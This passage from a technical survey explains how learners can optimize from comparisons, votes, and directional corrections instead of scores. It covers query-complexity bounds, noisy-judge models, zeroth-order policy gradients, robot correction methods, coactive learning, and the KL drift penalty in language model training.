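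In both searches, the learner uses only comparisons, not scores, to make updates and choose among candidates. On a line through a dome, comparing two neighbouring points shows whether the top lies ahead or behind, so the learner can discard half of the remaining segment. On the plane, it estimates the uphill direction and discards the region on the downhill side. After each search, it compares the result with the starting point and keeps the better one.

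The learner cannot calculate the step length, so it uses a line search instead. The ideal gradient step, θ + ∇J/L, is on the line, so the point on the line with the highest J is at least as good. The gain is therefore at least G²/(2L), where G is the length of the gradient.

The plane search provides the acceleration. At the highest point of a plane, J has no slope in any direction within the plane, so the next gradient is perpendicular to m and to the displacement from θ₀. Since each new unit vector is perpendicular to the sum of the earlier ones, m has length √K after K rounds, by Pythagoras' theorem. If the vectors all pointed the same way, its length would be K.

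Let Δ be the remaining shortfall in J. For a dome, Δ is at most ∇J · (θ* − θ), where θ* is the best point. Because the gradient is perpendicular to the displacement from θ₀, this equals ∇J · (θ* − θ₀). Dividing by G in each round and adding up the rounds gives

Σ Δ/G ≤ m · (θ* − θ₀) ≤ R√K

The average of Δ/G is therefore at most R/√K, so G is typically at least Δ√K/R. Plain gradient ascent guarantees only G ≥ Δ/R. Since the gain in each round depends on G², the guaranteed progress per round is about K times as large. After K rounds the shortfall is at most 2LR²/K², whereas plain gradient ascent guarantees only a bound on the order of LR²/K. The learner never needs the value of G, which is used only in the proof.

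With exact directions and searches, √(2A) rounds are enough, which is 15 for A = 100. The version that uses comparisons allows small errors in each step and takes 10√A rounds, or 100 for the same A. Richtárik and Mahran wrote the paper in collaboration with AI. An automated research system called LongTails produced a similar method with almost the same rate at about the same time.

### How many comparisons it takes

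Richtárik and Mahran compare the rates of several methods for smooth, dome-shaped objectives. The last column below shows each rate at d = 100 and A = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Feedback and method | Queries, order of growth | d = 100, A = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, normalized descent (steps along the estimated direction) | dA | 10,000 |
| Comparisons, cutting planes (each direction rules out a region) | d² | 10,000 |
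| Comparisons, line and plane search | d√A | 1,000 |
| Exact values, accelerated gradient method | d√A | 1,000 |

When A lies between 32 and d², no method that uses comparisons can beat d√A queries by more than a constant factor. Dorn and colleagues proved in 2026 that even a learner that sees exact values needs on the order of d√A queries. Such a learner can answer any comparison by looking up two values, so a problem that needs V values needs at least V/2 comparisons. When A is larger than d², cutting-plane methods are optimal up to logarithmic factors. So on these problems, a learner that gets one bit per query needs almost as few queries as one that gets exact scores.

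The omitted constants are large, however. For d = 100 and A = 100, the explicit bounds in Richtárik and Mahran's proofs come to about 9.2 million comparisons for their method and 1.8 million for the older cutting-plane method, so the older method has the better guarantee. Nearly all of the 9.2 million comparisons are for the plane searches, which need the same number whatever the value of d. With 1,000 parameters, the new method has the better guarantee, at 11 million comparisons against 195 million. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical run might need far fewer comparisons.

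The plane search also has to be extremely precise. For A = 100, it must find a point whose value is within about 5 × 10⁻²³ LR² of the highest on the plane. Richtárik and Mahran warn that ordinary computer arithmetic may not distinguish such close values. Their method also requires L, R and ε in advance and cannot detect when it has reached its target.

### Objectives with several peaks

A language model's objective J isn't concave in the model's parameters, so a line or plane search may find a local maximum that isn't the global one, and the proof no longer holds. The available guarantees for such objectives only cover reaching a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε.

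One method with such a guarantee is the stochastic three-point method. It compares the current point with two others, a short step away in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and keeps the best of the three. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, it needs about d/ε² comparisons. Their own method also estimates the curvature of J from comparisons and needs about d²/ε^1.5 if the curvature changes smoothly. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, their method needs 10 million comparisons and the three-point method needs 1 million. Their method has the better rate only when ε is below 1/d², which is 0.0001 here.

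Both guarantees ensure only that the learner visits a nearly flat point at some stage. The learner can't identify that point, because comparisons don't measure how steep the slope is. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest returning the point with the best value, which the learner can find through comparisons, although it may not be the flattest.

Each comparison between two policies also requires scoring many outputs, because J is an average over many outputs and a small change in the parameters usually changes it very little. If one policy solves 50.0% of problems and another solves 50.1%, a developer would have to score about 1.4 million outputs from each to pick the better one correctly 95% of the time. Finding just the signs of the slopes for a model with eight billion parameters would take eight billion such comparisons.

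*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, 2026) avoids this dependence on d by assuming that the gradient is sparse, meaning that only a small share of the parameters have slopes large enough to matter. Its method, ComPO, extracts a direction from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In experiments on Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, it improved on existing methods that train directly on such pairs. Comparisons are used both to update the model and in the final evaluation, which includes the share of answers that beat a rival's after a correction for length. The convergence guarantee covers only the basic version of ComPO. Besides sparsity, it requires a smooth objective and an oracle whose comparisons are consistent with that objective.

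### Judges who make mistakes

In the simplest model of noise, each answer is correct with probability p > ½, however close the two candidates are. Saha and colleagues' learner repeats each question until one answer has a statistically clear majority, then follows that answer. This takes on the order of 1/(p − ½)² answers per question and doesn't require knowing p. The total becomes dA/(p − ½)² answers, again ignoring logarithms.

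The method of Richtárik and Mahran keeps its d√A rate under this kind of noise, but using it requires knowing p. In the example with 9.2 million comparisons, judges with 60% accuracy would have to answer each question 953 times, or about 8.7 billion answers in total, for the whole run to be correct with 95% probability. As with votes on signs, repeating a question doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

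A fixed accuracy is unrealistic for people, who find it harder to choose between two candidates that are almost equally good. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, model this by assuming that an answer is correct with probability at least

½ + c |J(θ) − J(θ′)|^q

up to some ceiling, where c and q describe the judge. If q = 0, accuracy is the same for every pair. If q = 1, it falls towards ½ in proportion to the difference. This happens, for example, when a judge forms an impression of each candidate with normally distributed errors and reports the higher one. With c = 1 and q = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives 60% accuracy and a difference of 0.01 gives 51%. The number of repeats therefore rises about 100-fold when the difference shrinks tenfold. Improvement becomes harder to detect as the learner approaches the top, where the differences between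 nearby candidates are small.

Jamieson and colleagues prove bounds on the shortfall remaining after T comparisons. They assume strong convexity, which here means a dome that curves downwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere. Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds are as follows, where a and b are positive constants.

| Noise | No method can guarantee less than | Their method achieves |
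|---|---|---|
| Fixed accuracy (q = 0) | exp(−aT/d) | exp(−b√(T/d)) |
| Accuracy falls near ties (q > 0) | (d/T)^(1/(2q)) | d(d/T)^(1/(2q)) |

The shortfall can shrink exponentially when accuracy is fixed, but when q = 1, halving it takes four times as many comparisons. For d = 100 and a shortfall of 0.01, every method needs at least about a million comparisons, and the paper's method needs about ten billion. The two bounds depend on T in the same way but differ by a factor of d² in the number of comparisons.

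Jamieson and colleagues show that a learner given noisy scores can't reduce the shortfall faster than √(d/T) either. Noisy gradients allow a faster rate, in proportion to 1/T. To reduce the shortfall tenfold, a learner needs ten times as many noisy gradients but a hundred times as many noisy scores or comparisons. A source that can supply a direction therefore has an advantage over one that only scores or ranks, provided the direction is right on average.

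Many dome-shaped objectives have nearly flat regions, so they don't satisfy the strong convexity assumption. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) gives a method for these objectives that needs on the order of ε^(−4q) comparisons, for q ≥ 1, to reduce the shortfall to ε. When the assumption holds, the same approach needs on the order of ε^(−2q). For q = 1, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many comparisons without the assumption and four times as many with it.

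### What the noise reveals

Judges' mistakes near ties also let the learner compare how steep J is at different points. Suppose 52% of judges prefer a small step from one point, and 60% prefer an equally small step from another. If the chance of winning varies smoothly with the difference in J, then J rises about five times as steeply along the second step as along the first. Perfect judges would prefer the step unanimously in both places, so their answers wouldn't show this difference.

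Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong prove that comparisons with this kind of noise are enough to determine γ∇J, where γ is an unknown positive constant that is the same at every point. The learner can therefore tell where J is steeper, but not the gradient's true length. Estimating γ∇J with a mean-squared error of ε² takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With d = 100 parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million comparisons for one estimate at one point. Finding only the direction from exact comparisons takes between 1,000 and 2,000.

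The noise matters even more when people compare outputs instead of policies. A policy's J is an average over many prompts, but a judge sees two answers to one prompt. Suppose that increasing a parameter by z raises the reward by 3z on half of the prompts and lowers it by z on the rest. The average then rises by z. If it instead raises the reward by z on the first half and lowers it by 3z on the second, the average falls by z. Perfect judges would give the same answers in both cases. Chen and colleagues use this example to prove that exact comparisons on random samples may not be enough to determine even the direction of the gradient, however many the learner collects. If the judges' reliability depends smoothly on the difference in reward, they split more evenly over small changes than over large ones, and the direction can be identified again.

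### A policy gradient from votes

In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) use this information to train policies. Their judges compare trajectories, complete records of what a policy did over H steps. The probability that a judge prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₀ is F(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀)), where r is the unobserved reward and F is the link function. In the common Bradley–Terry model, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

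At each update, their algorithm, ZPG, does the following:

1. It picks a random direction v of length 1 and creates a second policy with parameters θ + δv.
2. It runs both policies to produce N pairs of trajectories.
3. It asks M judges about each pair and records the share that prefer the second policy's trajectory.
4. It applies the inverse of F to each share, which gives an estimated difference in reward, and averages the N estimates to get D.
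5. It updates the parameters: θ ← θ + α(d/δ)Dv, where α is the step size.

If 60 out of 100 judges prefer the second policy's trajectory, the inverse link of the Bradley–Terry model converts that share into an estimated reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. ZPG keeps vote shares away from 0 and 1, where the estimate would be infinite. It never trains a reward model to predict scores for new trajectories, but its updates do depend on the size of these estimated differences.

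Zhang and Ying assume that the learner knows F, that F is strictly increasing and its inverse is not too steep, and that J is smooth. After T updates, the average squared length of the gradient is then at most on the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^(3/2)/√N

The first term comes from trying one random direction at a time, the second from estimating a preference from a finite number of votes, and the third from the difference between a few trajectories and the policy's average behaviour. Like other methods for objectives with several peaks, this one is guaranteed only to reach a point where the objective is nearly flat.

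The distance δ can't be very small, as it could be with an exact oracle. With finitely many judges, the estimate in step 4 has a bias of up to about 1/√M, which step 5 multiplies by d/δ. A very small δ would make the bias larger than the signal, while a large δ would make the slope estimate less local. Zhang and Ying therefore let δ shrink only slowly as M and N grow.

The guarantee requires on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ votes in total, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the target for the squared gradient length. Doubling d multiplies this by 256, so the result shows that learning from votes is possible in principle, but the number of votes is impractical for a language model.

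Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a 5 × 5 grid with random rewards, where each move went in the opposite direction 40% of the time. The policy had 100 parameters. For each update, they collected 1,000 pairs of trajectories and had 1,000 simulated judges vote on each pair, for a total of a million votes. They used the true reward, which the learner never received, for the final evaluation.

| Method | Average reward, Bradley–Terry judges |
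|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 ± 0.09 |
| ZPG variant that changes only some parameters at a time | 1.91 ± 0.09 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons, then reinforcement learning (PPO) | 1.80 ± 0.09 |
| Online DPO, which trains directly on fresh preference pairs | 1.71 ± 0.09 |
| DPO, the same approach with pairs collected in advance | −4.13 ± 0.09 |

ZPG did best, but its margin of error overlaps with the reward model's, so these results don't establish an advantage over learning a score. ZPG clearly outperformed DPO. DPO's derivation assumes that actions have predictable results, which is true when a language model adds a token to a text but not on this grid. ZPG's rewards fluctuated more during training, and the fluctuations grew when Zhang and Ying reduced the number of judges.

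### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, take the opposite approach and use comparisons to produce the scores that ordinary reinforcement learning requires. They place an interface between the learning algorithm and the judges. The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a fixed reference trajectory τ₀. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, there are two possibilities:

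- If the remaining candidates nearly agree on how much better or worse τ is than τ₀, the interface returns that difference as the reward, without asking anyone.
- If they disagree, it asks the judges to compare τ with τ₀ several times and applies the inverse link to the share of votes. It returns the result and removes the candidates that do not fit it.

The algorithm works unchanged as long as it can tolerate small errors in its rewards. Rewards measured relative to τ₀ are enough, because the reward of τ₀ is a constant baseline.

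Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards. It needs on the order of D²/(a²g²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D measures how varied the candidate reward functions are, a is the smallest slope of the link function, and g is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate. This number doesn't depend on how many trajectories the algorithm samples, because the interface stops requesting comparisons once the candidate reward functions agree. A developer who asked judges about every trajectory would need more votes as training went on.

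The interface requires that the true reward function be among the candidates and that the link function be known. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if the link function is unknown, comparisons may not determine which policy is best, even when there are only two policies. The same is true if the judges always prefer the trajectory with the higher reward because, as in the example with the two halves of the prompts, their answers don't show how much better that trajectory is.

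The smallest slope a matters for the same reason. In the Bradley–Terry model, the factor 1/a² is about 26 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 22,600 if they can differ by 5. At a difference of 5, judges prefer the better trajectory more than 99% of the time, so it takes very many votes to distinguish a difference of 4.5 from one of 5. Comparing trajectories of similar quality would avoid this, but the interface compares every trajectory with the same τ₀.

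Some preferences don't fit any reward function. Judges may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case there is no best policy in the usual sense. For this case, Wang, Liu and Jin look for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy that judges prefer at least half the time against any alternative. This policy can be a random mixture of other policies. They find it by treating training as a game between two policies, where each policy's reward is its chance of being preferred to the other.

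## Corrections and nudges from people

A person who sees a robot pass too close to a vase can say "further left" without scoring the manoeuvre or comparing it with another. The comparison methods above use feedback to optimise an objective. A nudge can also help the learner infer the objective, because it rules out every objective under which moving left would have been a mistake. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build a method for teaching robots and tested it with volunteers.

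### From a nudge to a half-space

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and moves x metres to the left as it passes people and vases on its right. It chooses x to minimize a cost, which is the negative of an objective:

C(x) = x²/2 − (w₁p + w₂v)x

Here p and v are the numbers of people and vases. The first term discourages detours, and the weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much room the user wants the robot to leave for each person and each vase. The cost is lowest at x = w₁p + w₂v, but the robot doesn't know the weights.

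At first the robot knows only that both weights lie between 0 and 1, so the possible objectives form a square, with w₁ along the bottom and w₂ up the side. The robot guesses the centre, (0.5, 0.5), meets one person and one vase, and moves 1 metre to the left. The user says "further left". If the user is right, the true cost falls as x increases from 1, so its slope there, 1 − w₁ − w₂, is negative, which means that w₁ + w₂ > 1 for the true weights.

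This inequality describes a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary here is the diagonal from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right. The robot keeps the triangle above the diagonal, and its next guess is the middle of that triangle, (0.67, 0.67). It now meets one person and no vase, moves 0.67 metres, and hears "further right", so w₁ must be below 0.67. This second cut is vertical and leaves a smaller triangle with 22% of the square's area. The third guess is (0.44, 0.78).

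Both cuts pass exactly through the current guess. The robot picked the x that minimizes the cost under that guess, so the slope at x would be zero if the guess were right. A nudge in either direction indicates that the slope isn't zero, which contradicts the guess.

Jin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole trajectories. The cost is a weighted sum of r features, such as the square of a joint angle, plus a fixed term for missing the target. The user supplies a push a to the robot's controls at some moment, for example a turning force on one joint. The push is valid if

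−∇C(u; w*) · a > 0

where u is the planned sequence of controls and w* the true weights. In other words, the push must point less than 90° away from the direction in which the true cost falls fastest. The gradient is linear in the weights, so this condition becomes h · w* + b < 0. The robot can calculate h and b from its plan, the push and a model of its own dynamics.

Half of all pushes are valid, because whenever a push raises the cost, the opposite push lowers it (except for pushes at exactly 90°). Earlier methods also used the size of the push, and required the corrected motion to be better than the original. If the best position in the corridor is 1.3 metres and the robot is at 1 metre, a push to the left must be shorter than 0.6 metres to meet this requirement. Once the robot is at 1.2 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres. The user therefore has to be more careful as the robot improves,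 whereas "further left" stays valid until the robot reaches 1.3 metres.

### How fast the possibilities shrink

A cut through a guess near the edge of the remaining set might remove very little of it. The user chooses the direction of the cut, so the robot needs a guess that works well for any direction. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set. By a known theorem, any cut through this point removes at least 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of features. Each correction therefore removes at least half of the volume with two features and at least a seventh with seven.

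If no weight exceeds R in size, the volume falls below (2ε)^r after at most

K = r ln(R/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/r))

corrections. With four features, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 55. K grows roughly with the square of r, so 100 features would need about 39,000. Guessing the set's centre of gravity instead would remove at least 37% of the volume each time, whatever the number of features, and reduce the 39,000 to about 850. But the centre of gravity is much harder to compute.

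The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The true weights lie in the initial set.
- Every correction used for a cut is valid. If corrections are noisy, the robot can average several before it cuts, and only the average has to be valid.
- The robot's plan is at least locally optimal for its current guess.
- All the corrections aim at the same motion. A user who doesn't mind which side of an obstacle the robot takes, and asks for left on one run and right on the next, breaks this assumption.

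The theorem also bounds the volume of the remaining set but not its width, so the set's centre can still be far from the true weights. With two features and ε = 0.1, the final area is at most 0.04, which could be a square with sides of 0.2 or a strip 4 long and 0.01 wide. In a simulated pendulum task, however, the guesses approached the true weights after about 20 corrections, and the motion was already right after about 10.

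Neither the update nor the choice of the next guess uses a score or a comparison. However, the robot ends up with a cost function, which scores every possible motion, and it plans by minimizing that score. The nudges therefore replace scores as feedback from the user, but the policy still relies on an inferred score.

### Trials with people

Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers from Purdue University's College of Engineering for two simulated games. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to fly through a gate. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate, and the players corrected them with a keyboard. Each player completed five rounds of each game with the directional method and five with a method that also used the size of the correction, inferred from how long the player held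 down a key. The researchers balanced the order and did not tell players which method they were using. A round counted as a failure if the arm needed more than 20 corrections or the quadrotor more than 15.

| Outcome | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, success rate | 97.7% | 80.0% |
| Quadrotor, success rate | 94% | 82% |
| Arm, corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 |
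| Quadrotor, corrections per successful round | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences are statistically significant, although only just for the success rates (p ≈ 0.03). Ignoring size may not be what caused them, because the methods also learn differently. The directional method cuts the set of possible weights, while the other method moves its weights in small steps. A simulation gives more direct evidence about size. With pushes of 0.00125 units, the other method became unstable near the end of training, and with pushes of 0.0008 it was stable but slow. The directional method worked at either size.

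The players needed far fewer corrections than the theorem allows for because a round ended as soon as the robot completed its task, no matter how inaccurate its weights were.

Jin and colleagues also tried the method on a real quadrotor, with one user who was new to the work and had practised on the simulated game. The first flight missed the gate, and the user pushed the drone sideways. The second was too low, and the user pushed it up. On the third, the drone came too close to a pillar and made an emergency stop, but the user had already sent a sideways correction, which still counted. The fourth flight passed through the gate and landed on the target. The method can therefore work on hardware, but a single run is too little evidence to judge how reliable it is.

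In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to learn a safety limit instead of a cost function. Each correction narrows the possible limits in two ways, through its direction and through the assumption that people intervene while the robot is still safe. Fifteen participants succeeded in 89% of trials in each of two simulated games, with about 16 corrections per success. On a real robot arm that had to pour water into a sink while moving, they succeeded in 84% of trials, with about seven corrections.

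### Returning a better output

The method Jin and colleagues used for comparison descends from coactive learning, which *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) developed for systems such as search engines. In each round, the system receives a context x, such as a query, and presents an output y, such as a ranking of web pages. The user returns an output ȳ that is somewhat better but not necessarily the best. The user's utility is U(x, y) = w* · φ(x, y), where φ lists the features of the output and w* is unknown.

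Feedback is α-informative if

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

where y* is the best output. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that the user closes, and the slack ξ ≥ 0 measures how far a particular correction falls short of that. For example, suppose that the system's ranking has a utility of 0.6, the best possible ranking has 0.8, and α = 0.5. The user should return a ranking worth at least 0.7. If the user mistakenly returns one worth 0.5, then ξ = 0.2.

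The learning algorithm, called the preference perceptron, presents the output with the highest w · φ(x, y) and then updates its weights:

w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure its performance by regret, the average gap in utility between the best output and the one presented. If no feature vector is longer than R, the regret after T rounds is at most

(1/(αT)) Σ ξ_t + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

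The proof resembles the one for accelerated search with comparisons. The algorithm presented y because it scored highest under w, so the update never has a positive component along w, and the squared length of w grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds, w is no longer than 2R√T. The total utility added by the user's corrections equals w · w*, so it can't exceed 2R‖w*‖√T. If the outputs stayed bad, the corrections would keep adding large improvements, and the total would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed this limit. Because the feedback is α-informative, the limit on total improvement also limits regret.

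With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and α = 0.5, the second term is 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. It halves each time T quadruples, and Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The first term accounts for mistaken corrections. If one round in ten has a slack of 0.2 and the rest have none, it adds another 0.04, which remains as long as mistakes continue at that frequency. The algorithm doesn't require α as an input or any information about which corrections were wrong.

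Every update still uses a comparison, because it ranks the user's output above the system's. Unlike in the previous section, the user chooses the second candidate. This makes the comparison more informative, because the user can look for an improvement that the learner would not have tried. Only the final evaluation uses scores.

Users may not have to write the correction themselves. Shivaswamy and Joachims analysed records of 16 students who each used Google to answer ten questions, and built ȳ by moving all the clicked results to the top of the first ranking. By five assessors' relevance ratings, the new ranking was better for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10% and equally good for the rest. The 2026 paper *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* begins to develop a similar theory for language models, using users' edits to a model's draft as the correction.

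### Choosing the size of the step

When a user returns a whole corrected output, the learner can see how much changed. "Further left" gives only a direction, so a learner that adjusts its actions directly, without inferring an objective, has to choose the distance itself. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar addressed this problem in 2015 with COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), a method for continuous actions such as steering angles. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that the user gives each part of the action a signal h, which is +1 for more, −1 for less and 0 for no advice. The designer sets a basic step e in advance, and the policy's action moves in the direction h·e.

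COACH scales this step with a second model, H, that predicts the user's advice in each situation. In the version in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019), the multiplier is |H| plus a small constant. If H moves 30% of the way towards each new signal, it reaches 0.83 after five consecutive requests for "further left". If the requests alternate between left and right, it settles at about ±0.18. COACH therefore takes long steps while the advice is consistent and short ones when the user keeps reversing it, since repeated reversals probably mean that the action is nearly right.

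The update uses no score or comparison, but it treats the nudged action as correct. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticizes this assumption, especially for learners that retrain on stored corrections. Suppose the corridor robot is at 1 metre, is told "further left", and records 1.1 metres as the right answer. Once it has learned to move 1.4 metres, training on the old record will pull it back towards 1.1. The half-space w₁ + w₂ > 1 stays valid, because it records only that 1 metre was too little.

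Rewards can also determine the size of an adjustment. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), people's corrections to a robot determine which coordinated joint movements it may use to adjust its actions, and on what scale. The robot then practises alone and learns from a scalar task reward which adjustment to make within those limits.

### When a correction is wrong

Coactive learning can recover from a mistaken correction because later updates can move the weights back, whereas a half-space cut permanently excludes the weights it rules out. Suppose the true weights in the corridor are (0.6, 0.9), so the robot should move 1.5 metres when it passes one person and one vase. If the user's first nudge is mistakenly "further right", the robot keeps only weights with w₁ + w₂ < 1. It can then never move more than 1 metre in that situation, however often the user says "further left".

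Xie and colleagues report that wrong cuts were the main reason for failures in their user studies. In one drone trial, a player mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and couldn't correct the drone's path. Someone whose nudges are right 95% of the time has only a 44% chance of giving 16 in a row without a mistake. Yet participants succeeded 89% of the time, which suggests either that they made very few errors or that many wrong cuts still left weights that worked well enough.

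One remedy is to rule out reward functions less aggressively. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with comparisons between trajectories, which also divide the set of possible rewards in two. The method collects answers in batches and keeps every reward function that agrees with enough of them. With a batch of ten and a tolerance of 20%, it keeps any reward function that fits at least eight answers, so the true one is kept despite up to two errors.

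They tested this on simulated robots with a program as the judge. On a walking task, planning with the true reward scored 473. With no false answers, the new method scored 459 and a standard method of learning from comparisons scored 444. With 30% false answers, the new method scored 417 and the standard method scored 277. They used comparisons for the update and the true reward for the final evaluation.

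The test favoured the method because the program gave the same share of false answers in every batch and the tolerance matched that share. If each answer is independently wrong 20% of the time, 32% of batches of ten will contain more than two errors, and any one of those batches removes the true reward function. Raising the tolerance to 40% reduces this to about 3% of batches, but each batch then rules out fewer reward functions. As with majority votes on signs, a tolerance below one half does not help when most judges get a question wrong. A learner that eliminates hypotheses stated in language faces the same risk.

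### When the features are wrong

All the methods that infer an objective assume that some setting of the weights describes what the user wants. This assumption can fail because the initial range of weights is too narrow. Xie and colleagues prove that their method's guesses then move towards the edge of the range, which the robot can detect. In a simulated test with too small a range, the learner stopped after seven corrections with its guess close to the edge. The designer can then widen the range and start again.

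Widening the range doesn't help if a feature is missing. Suppose the user also wants the corridor robot to avoid wet floors, but none of its features measures wetness. With the same person and vase on the robot's right, the user says "further left" on dry days and "further right" when the floor on the left is wet. Both nudges are valid, but without a wetness feature they place contradictory requirements on w₁ and w₂, and soon no weights satisfy them all. In coactive learning, the same problem appears as persistent slack. When Shivaswamy and Joachims took corrections from real relevance ratings, which no weighting of their features fits exactly, the regret levelled off above zero.

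A robot can also succeed at its task without learning what the user cares about. Jin and colleagues gave the quadrotor only general features, such as its position along each axis and the square of that position. These were enough to shape a path through the gate, but none represented the gate. In Xie and colleagues' drone game, all the targets were above the gate, so most corrections came near its top edge. The learned safety limit matched that edge but not the bottom one, and the researchers expect the drone to fail if a new target is below the gate.

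Some methods ask the user about features directly. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) extends coactive learning by having users critique examples, and the system learns new features as well as preferences from these critiques. In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that a user's demonstrations have left unclear, names them in ordinary language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered the intended reward better than asking for random demonstrations. Language is useful here because a user can say "the floor is wet" instead of only moving the robot away from the puddle with the arrow keys.

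## What direction leaves out

Nudges and comparisons show a learner which option is better, but not by how much. A customer who never makes mistakes would rank three coffees in the same order whether they were worth 1, 2 and 3 points to her or 1, 2 and 100. More generally, noiseless comparisons give the same results for an objective J as for φ(J), where φ is any increasing function. This does no harm when the only aim is to maximize J, because J and φ(J) are highest at the same point. Richtárik and Mahran note that their method, with exact searches, visits the same points whether it maximizes J or φ(J).

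A directional critique doesn't give the size of a gain, so the learner has to set its step length some other way and can't weigh the gain against a drawback. If better beans add 50 cents to the price of a cup of coffee, whether to buy them depends on how much better they taste.

### The penalty for drift

Language model training usually includes a cost of this kind. A reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, as Lambert explains, so developers penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy π then maximizes

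E[r(y)] − λ KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The KL term is zero when the two models behave identically, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reward for A is higher by Δ. The reference picks each half the time, and λ = 1. If the policy picks A with probability p, the objective (leaving out the reward for B, which is a constant) is

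pΔ − p ln(2p) − (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

Its derivative is zero when ln(p/(1 − p)) = Δ, which gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). The best policy picks A 73% of the time if the gap Δ is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 4.

| How often the policy picks A | Objective if the gap is 1 | Objective if the gap is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no training) | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 73% | 0.62 | 2.81 |
| 98% | 0.38 | 3.33 |

A perfect judge prefers A in both cases, so noiseless comparisons don't show which policy to choose. A wrong guess can leave the policy worse than the untrained reference, as happens when the gap is 1 and the policy picks A 98% of the time.

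Richtárik and Mahran describe the same obstacle for general objectives. A standard way to speed up optimization is to add a penalty for distance from the starting point. J and 4J give identical comparisons without the penalty, but can disagree once it is included. If the penalty is 2, a move that raises J by 1 is a net loss under J but a net gain under 4J, which rises by 4. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that multiplying all rewards by a constant never changes noiseless comparisons. It does change the best policy when training includes a bonus for randomness. In the two-answer example, this bonus is equivalent to the drift penalty.

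Developers can instead set a fixed limit on drift. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that every policy that is best under a penalty is also best under some limit. With a limit of 0.111, the best policy in the example picks A 73% of the time, whatever the gap is. But the right limit depends on the gap, so developers still have to guess which limit to set.

With three answers, knowing their order isn't enough to determine the best policy, even when the limit is given. Suppose the reference policy picks each answer equally often, the limit is 0.4, and the best and worst answers are worth 1 and 0. If the middle answer is worth 0.1, the best policy picks the best, middle and worst answers 77%, 13% and 10% of the time. If the middle answer is worth 0.9, the shares are 61%, 38% and 1%.

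### How disagreement reveals size

Judges who make mistakes can supply the missing magnitude, as they did for ZPG. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a positive strength s and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability s_A/(s_A + s_B). If s = e^r, where r is the answer's reward, this becomes 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), the link function introduced earlier. Judges prefer A 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 98% if it is higher by 4. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the log-odds of a preference exactly equal the difference in reward.

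Developers use this model to train reward models, which score new answers. According to Lambert, the standard loss for each comparison is −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If 73 of 100 judges prefer A to B, the total loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(73/27), or about 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this noisy kind, between all possible pieces of behaviour, a learner can work out the reward of everything that can happen. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. The same votes imply different gaps under different assumptions about the judges:

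| Assumption about judges | 73.1% prefer A | 98.2% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | gap of 1 | gap of 4 |
| Bradley–Terry, judges twice as sensitive to the gap | gap of 0.5 | gap of 2 |
| Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 | gap of 0.62 | gap of 2.10 |
| Choice in proportion to reward | A worth 2.7 times as much as B | A worth 55 times as much as B |

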